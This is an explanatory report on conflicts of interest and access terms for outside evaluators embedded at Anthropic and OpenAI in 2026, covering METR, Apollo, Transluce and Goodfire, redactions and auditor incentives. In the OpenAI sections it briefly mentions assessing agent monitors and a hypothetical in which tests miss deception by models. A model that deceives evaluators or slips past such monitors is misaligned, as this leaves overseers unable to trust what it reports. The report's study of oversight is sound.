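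The obvious way to train newcomers is apprenticeship, in which they work beside experienced evaluators on real audits. This takes the evaluators' time and also requires the companies' cooperation. A company that had agreed to show its most sensitive records to two evaluators, for example, would have to show them to a trainee as well.

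## What makes an auditor independent

Many of the people who know enough to audit a frontier AI company have worked at one, hope to work at one, or have friends who do. Such a tie is a conflict of interest if it could bias the auditor's judgement, even if the auditor has done nothing wrong. The conflict gives readers a reason to doubt the audit, and they can't check the evidence that the company keeps secret.

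### How ties can bias a finding

Few auditors would invent a result to please a company. Bias is more likely to affect small judgements, such as whether to press a manager who half answered a question, which redactions to contest, or whether to call a risk "low" or "very low".

An auditor who depends on a company's fees has a reason to want the next contract. The pressure is greatest when the fee depends on the result, but a fixed fee can have a similar effect if the company chooses its own auditor. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) describes a policy that leaves some of this risk in place. Apollo generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price, but it refuses work whose payment depends on the outcome. It also refuses grants and investments from organisations it evaluates.

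Equity can bias an auditor even if nobody at the company tries to. An auditor with shares in the company loses money if a critical report lowers the share price, and one with shares in a rival may gain. Hope of a job at the company is harder to detect than equity, because the auditor doesn't have to tell anyone about it. Someone who plans to apply to Anthropic next year may not want to embarrass the people who will read the application.

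An evaluation group also needs companies to keep giving it access, since it has little to study otherwise. METR has admitted that this need affected some of its choices about redactions and drafting.

Auditors find it unpleasant to accuse a friend or spouse, and an auditor married to an employee may share the money at stake. Auditors are also more easily convinced by explanations from people they are close to. An auditor who trusts a manager may not ask for the record that would confirm what the manager says. Evaluators who work in the company's office make friends there more easily, and they may hear the company's account of a problem over lunch before seeing any evidence.

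Shared beliefs could bias a finding in either direction. An evaluator who thinks advanced AI might kill everyone could exaggerate a risk, or could go easy on the company that seems most careful. If one donor funds most evaluators, they may all study the risks that the donor cares about and neglect the same others. If the donor has also invested in an AI company, that could influence evaluators who know about the investment, even if the donor never mentions it.

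### The evaluators' own rules

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter on how frontier AI companies should treat embedded evaluators, members of outside organisations who work inside a company with access to its internal systems. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, a network of twelve organisations that includes METR. The Forum published the letter on September 18, days after several company heads offered to let evaluators in. More than 200 people have signed it, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. The signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the heads of several groups that might do the evaluations.

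The letter's independence condition, one of five, would exclude any evaluation organisation that a frontier AI company owns or governs, that does other significant business with such a company, or that accepts payment contingent on its findings. It would also require evaluators to keep full editorial control and to disclose and mitigate their conflicts of interest. Read strictly, it would stop Accenture from evaluating Anthropic, because Accenture is a major customer of Anthropic's. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. A large consulting firm can easily avoid financial dependence, but it might find operational dependence harder to avoid if its developers come to rely on Claude Code.

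The signatories also want each company to embed several organisations with expertise in different risks. Evaluators should be free to tell the public where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.

The condition on transparency covers the evaluators' methods, findings, access and terms. Under it, companies should limit non-disclosure agreements and let evaluators speak directly to the board. They could redact a report only through a time-limited process, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. The exception for intellectual property is wide and could probably cover most of what Anthropic removed from METR's October assessment, though METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material.

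Another condition would protect evaluators from retaliation for using reasonable methods or reaching unflattering conclusions. The signatories mention protection from lawsuits and funding that continues after a critical report. Proposals for a neutral paymaster try to provide that funding. But a company can retaliate most easily by not inviting the evaluator back, which is very hard to distinguish from an ordinary business decision.

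Evaluators should have the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff. This matters for independence because a company that selects all the evidence can influence even an impartial evaluator's conclusion.

The letter sets no specific conditions on former employees, relatives or cooling-off periods. For more detail, the signatories point to AEF-1, a standard that the Forum published in December 2025 with a checklist for evaluators to complete. METR (2025) reported that its staff had contributed to the standard, and METR, Transluce and SecureBio were among the first to adopt it. Under AEF-1, the company being evaluated must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances. Evaluators must publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy, and disclose conflicts relevant to each evaluation.

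Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, found several gaps in the checklist. It covers evaluation staff who "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors", but not those who left such a company last month or have a job offer from one. By contrast, the scientific journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who used to work at an AI company, gave his shares to his sister, and accepts a much better-paid job there during the evaluation. No specific checklist item would catch any of this.

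Some of Bak-Coleman's examples are real. One person who worked on METR's October assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, but METR could answer "no" to the question about simultaneous employment. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on the *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, and the report's checklist does not mention his earlier job. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, received an investment from Anthropic in 2025. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but its ban on control applies only to the company under evaluation.

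The criticism of the checklist is fair, though the gaps matter less if evaluators take the general duty to disclose seriously. METR seems to have done so with the job talks, since Bak-Coleman's source for them is METR's own disclosures. But a standard should not depend on evaluators volunteering what the checklist omits.

Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, last updated in November 2026, reports that 32% of Transluce's 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. It took no money from the companies themselves. Transluce may accept payment for evaluations but says it has not yet carried out a paid one. It holds no equity in AI developers, and it recuses people from evaluating a developer's systems if they work for that developer or have a significant financial interest in it, directly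 or through a spouse or dependant.

More than a third of Transluce's revenue came from people who work at two of the companies it might evaluate, and many of them probably own shares in their employers. This is a problem, though Transluce deserves credit for publishing such awkward figures, which few organisations do. The larger group of donors works for a rival of OpenAI, so a sceptic could suspect Transluce of evaluating OpenAI too harshly as easily as too kindly. The percentages may also understate the connection, because Transluce counts only donors who were employees when they gave, which excludes someone who left Anthropic in March and donated in April.

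### How financial auditors handle the same ties

Financial auditors have faced these problems for much longer, and their rules are stricter. In the United States, most of the rules for auditors of listed companies come from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the collapse of the energy company Enron. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also earned large consulting fees from the company.

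| Tie | US auditors of listed companies | Closest rule for AI evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | The firm, the audit team and their spouses and dependants may hold none directly, whatever the amount | Transluce recuses staff with a "significant" interest, including a spouse's or dependant's |
| Relatives' jobs | A team member's spouse, parent, child or sibling may not hold an accounting or financial oversight post at the client | General duty to disclose under AEF-1 |
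| Past job at the client | Former employees may not audit a period in which they worked there | AEF-1 and Transluce ask about current employment |
| Talks about a job at the client | The auditor must report them and leave the team | No specific item in AEF-1 |
| Taking a senior financial post at the client | One-year cooling-off period, or the firm loses the audit | No specific item in AEF-1 |
| Long service | The lead partner must hand over after five years and stay away for five | None in the Forum's letter or Transluce's policy |
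| Other business | Ban on bookkeeping and many other services for the client | The Forum's letter opposes "other significant commercial business" |
| Payment that depends on the result | Banned | The Forum's letter opposes it, and Apollo refuses it |

Regulators enforce these rules even when the ties are not financial. In 2016 Ernst & Young paid $9.3 million to settle SEC charges that partners on two audits had grown too close to client executives. One partner was in a romantic relationship with a client's chief accounting officer.

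Companies normally pay the accountants who audit them, a weakness that some AI evaluators have avoided. METR, for example, takes no fee. The comparison with accounting is also inexact for former employees. Accounts cover a past period, so a former employee can avoid auditing the years she worked at the company and audit later ones with little difficulty. A frontier model may depend on training methods that a former employee helped design years earlier, so it is harder to say when she is no longer examining her own work.

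The biggest difference is who writes the rules. The Forum's members wrote AEF-1 for themselves, and Bak-Coleman notes that about a third of its 39 references are to their own work and that none deal with the large literature on conflicts of interest. Accountants also had more control over their own standards until the Enron scandal led Congress to create a public board that inspects audit firms.

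### The dispute over METR

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, with METR as the example. He compared this to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answered "No".

Gyges's most serious objection is about personal ties and relies on METR's own disclosures. METR had written that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it worked from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally count as having a conflict of interest, and that the accountant's managers should have no such history either. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to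 recuse itself by that standard.

Gyges also questions METR's finances, because AI companies give it free use of models that would otherwise cost it a great deal. Some of this free use is unavoidable, since testing a model requires running it. But METR also uses the models for its general research and engineering, where free access is harder to distinguish from a donation.

The argument about donors concerns Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient Giving funded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, and later funded a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that the money would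 reach METR, but admits having no proof.

Curi reported related criticisms two days later. Critics had singled out people at METR for their links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find ways to do the most good and has put much of its money into reducing AI risk. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. Some White House officials and AI executives considered the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies.

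METR says it takes no funding from frontier AI companies. It also refuses donations from their employees, which is stricter than Transluce's policy, and its supporters range from the Pew and Packard foundations to the UK AI Security Institute. This answers the simplest accusation, that the companies pay METR, but it doesn't cover investors. METR also receives money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. An evaluator that worries about donations from a company's employees has at least as much reason to worry about donations from the company's early investors.

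On the marriage, a METR spokesperson told Curi that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. If so, there was no board seat to disclose during the investigation. Under the accountants' rule on relatives, the appointment would be a problem for any later work on OpenAI by the same investigator, but not for an investigation that was already over. A stricter rule would also cover appointments under discussion, and applying it would require knowing when the talks began.

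AI companies and safety officials defend the wider pattern of ties by saying that AI research has always been a small, close-knit community. This is true and explains why the ties exist, but it doesn't make it any easier for an auditor to accuse a friend.

METR's published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports contain pointed criticism, which suggests that METR's ties to the company have not made it submissive. But the reviews also accept Anthropic's main conclusions about risk, and outsiders cannot tell whether an auditor with weaker ties would have done the same, or what METR decided not to pursue.

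Gyges is right about the comparison with banking. A bank supervisor works for the state and the bank can't end the supervision, whereas Anthropic can ask METR to leave. That makes METR's dependence on access more serious than its friendships, and moving to another office or finding new donors would not remove that dependence. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, raised similar doubts in October about whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight. Whether such an approach does so depends partly on each company's contract terms.

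### Strict rules and a small pool

A rule against every tie would exclude many of the people who could do the work. The estimate of 50 to 380 qualified people worldwide assumes that 60% to 80% of otherwise suitable candidates have no disqualifying ties. If stricter rules halved those shares, the total would fall to between about 25 and 190.

The wording of a cooling-off rule can greatly change which companies an auditor may audit. METR's staff list includes Joe Benton (formerly of Anthropic), Josh Engels (formerly of Google DeepMind) and Cunningham (formerly of OpenAI). A two-year cooling-off period that applied only to a former employer would still let each of them audit the other two companies. If the rule also covered direct competitors, as AEF-1's question about current employment does, none of them could audit any of the three until the period ended.

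Rotating auditors would also be difficult. A large accounting firm can choose from hundreds of partners to replace a lead partner, while METR has a few dozen technical staff, only some of whom could lead an audit. Replacing the lead person every few years might be manageable, but replacing the whole auditing organisation would mean teaching a new group how the AI company works, and there are few groups to choose from.

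Loose rules can also make auditors harder to trust, and an audit of secret evidence is useful to the public only if people believe the auditor. In an earlier post, Bak-Coleman asked how readers would feel if the companies were BP and Shell instead of AI companies, and a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" paid the evaluators. Most would be suspicious, however honest the evaluators were. One scandal over an evaluator's undisclosed shares could discredit the whole field, including evaluators who had followed strict rules.

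The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA, 2024) describes its independence policy as a balance between attracting the best experts and protecting itself from undue influence. Before they start, experts must declare their interests from the previous five years, and they must update the declaration at least once a year. EFSA screens the declarations itself, so experts don't decide whether their own interests matter.

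### Which remedies help

Disclosure is the easiest remedy and disqualifies no auditors, but readers may not know how to adjust for what they learn. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked volunteers to estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Advisers who profited from high estimates exaggerated more when they had to disclose this than when they could hide it, and the volunteers did not discount their advice enough. An AI auditor has more of a reputation to protect than an adviser in an experiment, but a reader who learns that an evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic still can't tell which parts of the evaluation to distrust.

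Recusal removes the conflicted person, so readers don't have to adjust for the conflict themselves. It works well for clear ties, such as owning shares in the company or having a spouse who works there, and METR could probably replace one or two people on a team. It works less well when the conflicted person manages the others, or when half the staff have the same friends. Recusing people only from decisions would waste less expertise. According to Bak-Coleman, the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology let a panel member with a relevant tie join the discussion but not vote on recommendations that the tie affects. Similarly, a former Anthropic engineer could tell auditors which records to ask for, while someone else judged what they meant.

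Using several auditors helps only if they are unlikely to make the same mistake. Suppose each of two evaluators has a 30% chance of overlooking a flaw. If their reasons for missing it are unrelated, both will miss it 9% of the time. If both would miss it because they trust the same people or share assumptions, the figure stays at 30%. Bak-Coleman complains that many of the Forum's members share donors and former colleagues, so adding another member may achieve less than it appears to. An accounting firm or a university group would bring a different outlook but might be less able to find the flaw.

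Evaluators currently judge their own conflicts, a weakness in all these remedies that outside review of the auditors would address. METR's policy includes a sensible test, in which staff write down the full details of a conflict and consider whether a "reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would trust the assessment materially less after reading them, but the staff applying it are affiliated with METR. Gyges proposes that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly. A public body would be better, because METR would choose and pay the firm, but even a hired reviewer could check share ownership, recent jobs, family ties and the sources of donations. This work requires no knowledge of frontier models, so it would not take anyone away from the audits.

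## What happened when evaluators entered Anthropic and OpenAI

The September 2026 pledges to let outside evaluators into frontier AI companies began with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In a passage that Gyges quotes, Amodei asked every frontier AI company to give "ongoing, employee-like access to a team of embedded third-party evaluators" and committed Anthropic to doing so without waiting for its rivals. The evaluators' work would be closer to an audit than to a test, since they would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trained them.

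Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded with his own pledge, which Mowshowitz dates to September 12. Altman said independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to internal company systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Employee-level access usually gives evaluators nearly the same access to internal tools, documents and staff as the company's own risk staff have, but nobody has settled the details. When Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture on September 18, it wrote that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report findings. Each company therefore had to define for itself the access its chief executive had promised.

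### Anthropic's evaluators

Anthropic announced on October 15 that a team from METR had started work. According to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

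METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories defined in advance, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may publicly describe these redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the removed information.

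METR's right to criticise redactions gives Anthropic a reason to use them sparingly. But if the two disagreed over a redaction, readers would learn that METR objected without being able to see the material and judge who was right.

If all six people METR placed at Anthropic come from the 25 technical staff on its website, METR has committed nearly a quarter of them to one company. Gyges had objected in September that METR lacked the staff to be a meaningful check on Anthropic. Six people can follow a few questions closely, but Anthropic had at least 40 technical safety researchers in 2025, and an audit has to cover the work of many other teams too.

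Access also doesn't guarantee a good evaluation. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, thinks evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well. Embedded evaluators' studies of private records are harder to repeat than tests on a public model, because another group would need the company to let it in too.

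Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. The Accenture partnership is much the larger financially. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Together that is at least $400 million a year, more than four times the £66 million that the UK AI Security Institute receives. Even a small part of it, spent on salaries, would let Accenture compete with METR and the government institutes for the few people who can do the work. Anthropic is therefore helping to build the capacity of a firm that will evaluate it, and it acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

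### METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic

On November 5, METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If models help build their successors, a company could make dangerous advances faster than outsiders or its own safety staff can check them.

METR began the work on August 12, a month before the pledges, and finished on October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power for training, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of models, mostly for analysing the data. The study addressed one question at one company and took about 28 person-weeks.

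METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and gradable results. The uncertainty is large, and METR said it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. Brinsa (2026) adds in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that most, but not all, of the METR team held this view.

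Some of the evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025. In its main analysis, the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, so the past year brought about two years of progress at the old pace.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other assumptions, such as how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have understated its models' abilities, or that Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than other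 developers do. The best models also already score close to the maximum on the benchmarks, which makes further progress hard to see.

The benchmarks alone would therefore be weak evidence for a doubling. METR also based its judgement on interviews and on internal evidence it could not publish.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the acceleration. It thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the increase, perhaps 80%, though it called that figure a guess. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

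In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. An engineer who sets up experiments 12 times faster may still have to wait for a training run, and many of the experiments will fail. A company could sincerely report such a poll as proof of an enormous speed-up, or dismiss it altogether. The outside evaluators compared it with other evidence and arrived at a much smaller estimate.

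METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. But researchers reported "signs of life", which suggested that such contributions might come soon.

Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised METR's finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. That is broader than what METR measured, because nobody knows how far gains on well-specified tasks carry over to open-ended work.

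Private access also let METR check what Anthropic had told the public. According to Brinsa, Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also thought the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

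The public statement was not false, but readers could not have known how close the estimate was to the threshold. An auditor could correct this kind of misleading impression without uncovering any dishonesty.

### What Anthropic kept private

For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much wider right than the one it announced in October. METR started the assessment two months before that announcement, which may explain the difference.

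METR lists the kinds of evidence it saw but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (improvement from better methods rather than more computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Some of this might reveal how Anthropic builds its models and so fall into one of the narrower categories, but it isn't obvious that those categories would cover a forecast. METR's next assessment should show whether the October terms make much difference.

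Anthropic also influenced what METR studied. The access exceeded METR's expectations, according to Brinsa, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR worked from records and interviews. It neither requested nor received a chance to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them.

Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic may have had a good reason, but the question was a fairly simple one about its priorities, and an inspector with a legal right of entry could have insisted on an answer.

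Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the missing details could show other laboratories how to progress faster.

In late November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for an unredacted copy of METR's report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on December 4. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but conceded that the redactions made them hard for others to verify, a trade-off White said the company was still assessing.

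Byrne (2026) replied that day in a letter with the same title. He recognised the case for not publishing commercial secrets, but said that it did not prevent Anthropic from showing them to a parliamentary committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

Byrne has the stronger argument. Anthropic says it worries that rivals would benefit, but it has already shown the same material to METR in confidence. Anthropic could fairly answer that every additional reader increases the risk of a leak, and that METR itself had two security incidents this year. If the committee gets the report, it will also need help interpreting evidence that METR says has several plausible readings, and some of the few outsiders who could help are at METR.

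### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced on November 16 that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would carry out its first embedded assessments. Broadly, they will study whether its models behave as intended during training and internal use, and whether its safeguards would catch any unintended behavior.

Apollo's four-month pilot amounts to two person-years of work if all six of its evaluators are full time. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and OpenAI has provisionally agreed to a second METR study, of the system that monitors its agents.

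Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a possible buyer is an unusually difficult client to criticise because its opinion could affect the price of the whole company.

The new terms are more open than those OpenAI used a year earlier. OpenAI said in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it reviewed and approved outside assessors' publications to check their accuracy and protect confidential information. Its sample contract clauses treated both the output of unreleased models and the terms of the contract as confidential, so an assessor bound by them might have needed permission even to tell readers what conditions it had worked under.

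Apollo Research, by contrast, has the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its pilot, which it calls "meta-transparency" and considers essential to the agreement. OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be removed from Apollo's two reports, including evidence for their conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect what readers can judge.

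### Transluce's terms as an example

Transluce has published the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. From early December, its staff will work at OpenAI's offices with access to a few models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw chain of thought, the unedited reasoning that a model writes before it answers. They will also see selected alignment tests, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and documents from OpenAI's safety cases. They may also run some of their own tests.

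Transluce can ask OpenAI for more, and OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This is a sensible safeguard, because readers wouldn't otherwise know about a refusal. But it works only if Transluce knows what to ask for, and outsiders often don't know which records a company has.

OpenAI must approve each member of the team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is reasonable for people who will handle unreleased models. But it also lets OpenAI help judge whether its own examiners are impartial, and the company could reject an inconvenient candidate on grounds that outsiders would find hard to dispute. Transluce and its staff take no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and workspace.

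Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI will see it before publication and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can say publicly if these restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

The restriction on internal models is the most serious weakness in the agreement. Suppose Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests miss deception in both a released model and a more capable internal one. The public report could describe only the problem with the released model, even though the internal model might be more dangerous. After the Hugging Face attack, the public has good reason to care about what models do before release.

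The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which Transluce describes as an independent oversight committee. If Transluce has a disagreement, it would first raise it with its contact at OpenAI, then with executives and the committee. If that isn't enough, it can approach the committee directly. This is better than leaving disputes to the managers whose work Transluce is examining, but no one outside OpenAI's own structure can settle them.

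Transluce's terms don't specify who can end the pilot early. Under the terms, both sides intend to follow it with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access. This may be a good way to build trust, but Transluce could lose the later assessment if its first report annoys OpenAI. Transluce will document its working conditions under AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard.

| Question | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
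|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the staff? | – | – | OpenAI |
| Who pays? | METR took no payment for its November assessment; Anthropic gave it free use of models | – | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace |
| What do they see? | Roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety-case documents |
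| Which employees may talk? | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Pre-approved staff; others only once OpenAI knows | The terms mention no interviews |
| What may they publish? | Their own assessments, without information in narrow categories | Two reports, subject to requests for redaction | A report on released models only, subject to requests for redaction |
| How do they settle disputes? | METR can criticise redactions publicly | Apollo can explain publicly how redactions limit its reports | OpenAI contact, then executives and a committee of the Foundation's board |
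| Who can end it? | Anthropic, according to Gyges | Due to end after four months | Due to end after six weeks; no rule on ending early |

### Criticism of OpenAI's programme

NPR reported that many AI safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None had access to the company's internal Slack.

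The missing messages matter because they can show who had doubts and whether anyone answered them, while formal documents usually record what a company decided. Messages might be the only place an auditor could learn whether staff had read a worrying test result before a release.

Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots because OpenAI had set them up voluntarily and chosen credible partners. But he noted that OpenAI presented them as meeting its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger promise. Transluce agrees with the critics on the main point, saying that its own access "is not comparable" to employee-level access.

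In September, Apollo Research argued that meaningful external testing required embedded evaluators with the same access as employees, but two months later it accepted narrower access. It may have decided that limited access was better than none, and it had at least secured the right to tell readers about the limits.

OpenAI replied that there were no standards for embedded evaluations, and that it expected to deepen these relationships and share what it learned. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on frontier assurance, said assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models OpenAI's researchers use. The company also said assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

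The lack of standards is a fair reason to begin with pilots, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI gave evaluators less than Altman had promised, especially since Anthropic faced the same problem and offered its evaluators more.

OpenAI's programme has one advantage over METR's November assessment of Anthropic, which relied on the company's records and scores. Transluce will be able to test an internal OpenAI model directly, and METR will be able to sample intermediate versions from a major training run, setting its own priorities and choosing its own experiments. A narrow assessment with direct testing may answer some questions better than wide access to documents would, but it can't show whether the company as a whole keeps its promises.

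### The risk to employees who speak

By early October, before these pilots began, OpenAI had dismissed three researchers over accusations that they had shared confidential information with METR. Companies have legitimate secrets, and an employee who shares training methods without permission may break a contract even if the recipient is a trusted evaluator. But evaluators depend on staff to tell them about undocumented problems. Even without knowing who was right, colleagues of the dismissed researchers could conclude that they might lose their jobs for talking to an evaluator.

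OpenAI's rules for Apollo reduce that risk only for staff on the approved list, who have clear permission to talk. If anyone else approaches the assessors, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive.

Apollo also can't publish information from a conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

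If an engineer who is not on the list knew that OpenAI's monitoring system had stopped working for a weekend, she could tell her manager, who might already know, or approach Apollo and accept that OpenAI would find out. Apollo would still need OpenAI's confirmation or separate evidence, such as a log, before it could publish. A log would settle the matter, but Apollo might never think to ask for it without her. If she remembered the dismissals, she might well say nothing.

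Anthropic's approach is better in this respect because it encourages staff in general to share information with METR. But encouragement doesn't protect employees from punishment, and they may be unsure whether it covers an embarrassing subject that METR hasn't asked about. Both companies could reduce this uncertainty with a written rule that lists the subjects any employee may discuss privately with an embedded evaluator and forbids managers to punish anyone for doing so. The rule could still exclude specific secrets, such as the details of a training method. It would cost little and require no additional evaluators, and the current ones would probably learn more.

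## Who appoints, approves and pays the auditors

Anthropic and OpenAI each chose which outsiders to let in during 2026 and can decide whether to invite them back. In many other industries, the audited company also chooses its auditor, and pays it, so an auditor that wants the next contract has a reason to be lenient.

Rough arithmetic shows how strong this pressure can be. Suppose an auditing firm makes a profit of $200,000 a year from an AI company and hopes to keep the work for five years, for a total of $1 million. If an honest but harsh report raises the chance of losing the client straight away from 10% to 50%, it costs the firm $400,000 on average. A mild report costs the firm money only if the problem later comes to light and people blame the auditor. If the chance of that is 5%, the damage to the firm would have to exceed $8 million for the harsh report to be more profitable. Rechecking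 audits often enough to raise that chance to 20% would lower the threshold to $2 million.

The arithmetic leaves out that most auditors also care about doing their job well. But an audit system shouldn't depend on auditors being willing to lose money by being honest.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence that these incentives matter comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). Gujarat required factories with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly audit, and each factory hired and paid its own auditor. Working with the state's pollution regulator, the economists randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories to a different system for two years.

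Under the new system, factories no longer chose their auditors, who were assigned at random. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements. Soon after the audits, independent technicians repeated the measurements at a random sample of the factories. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but the technicians' own measurements showed that 59% did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Factories in the new system also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters accounted for most of the reduction.

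Some auditors worked under both systems in the same period and reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests that the old system's incentives were the problem, and that recruiting more honest auditors would not have been enough to fix it.

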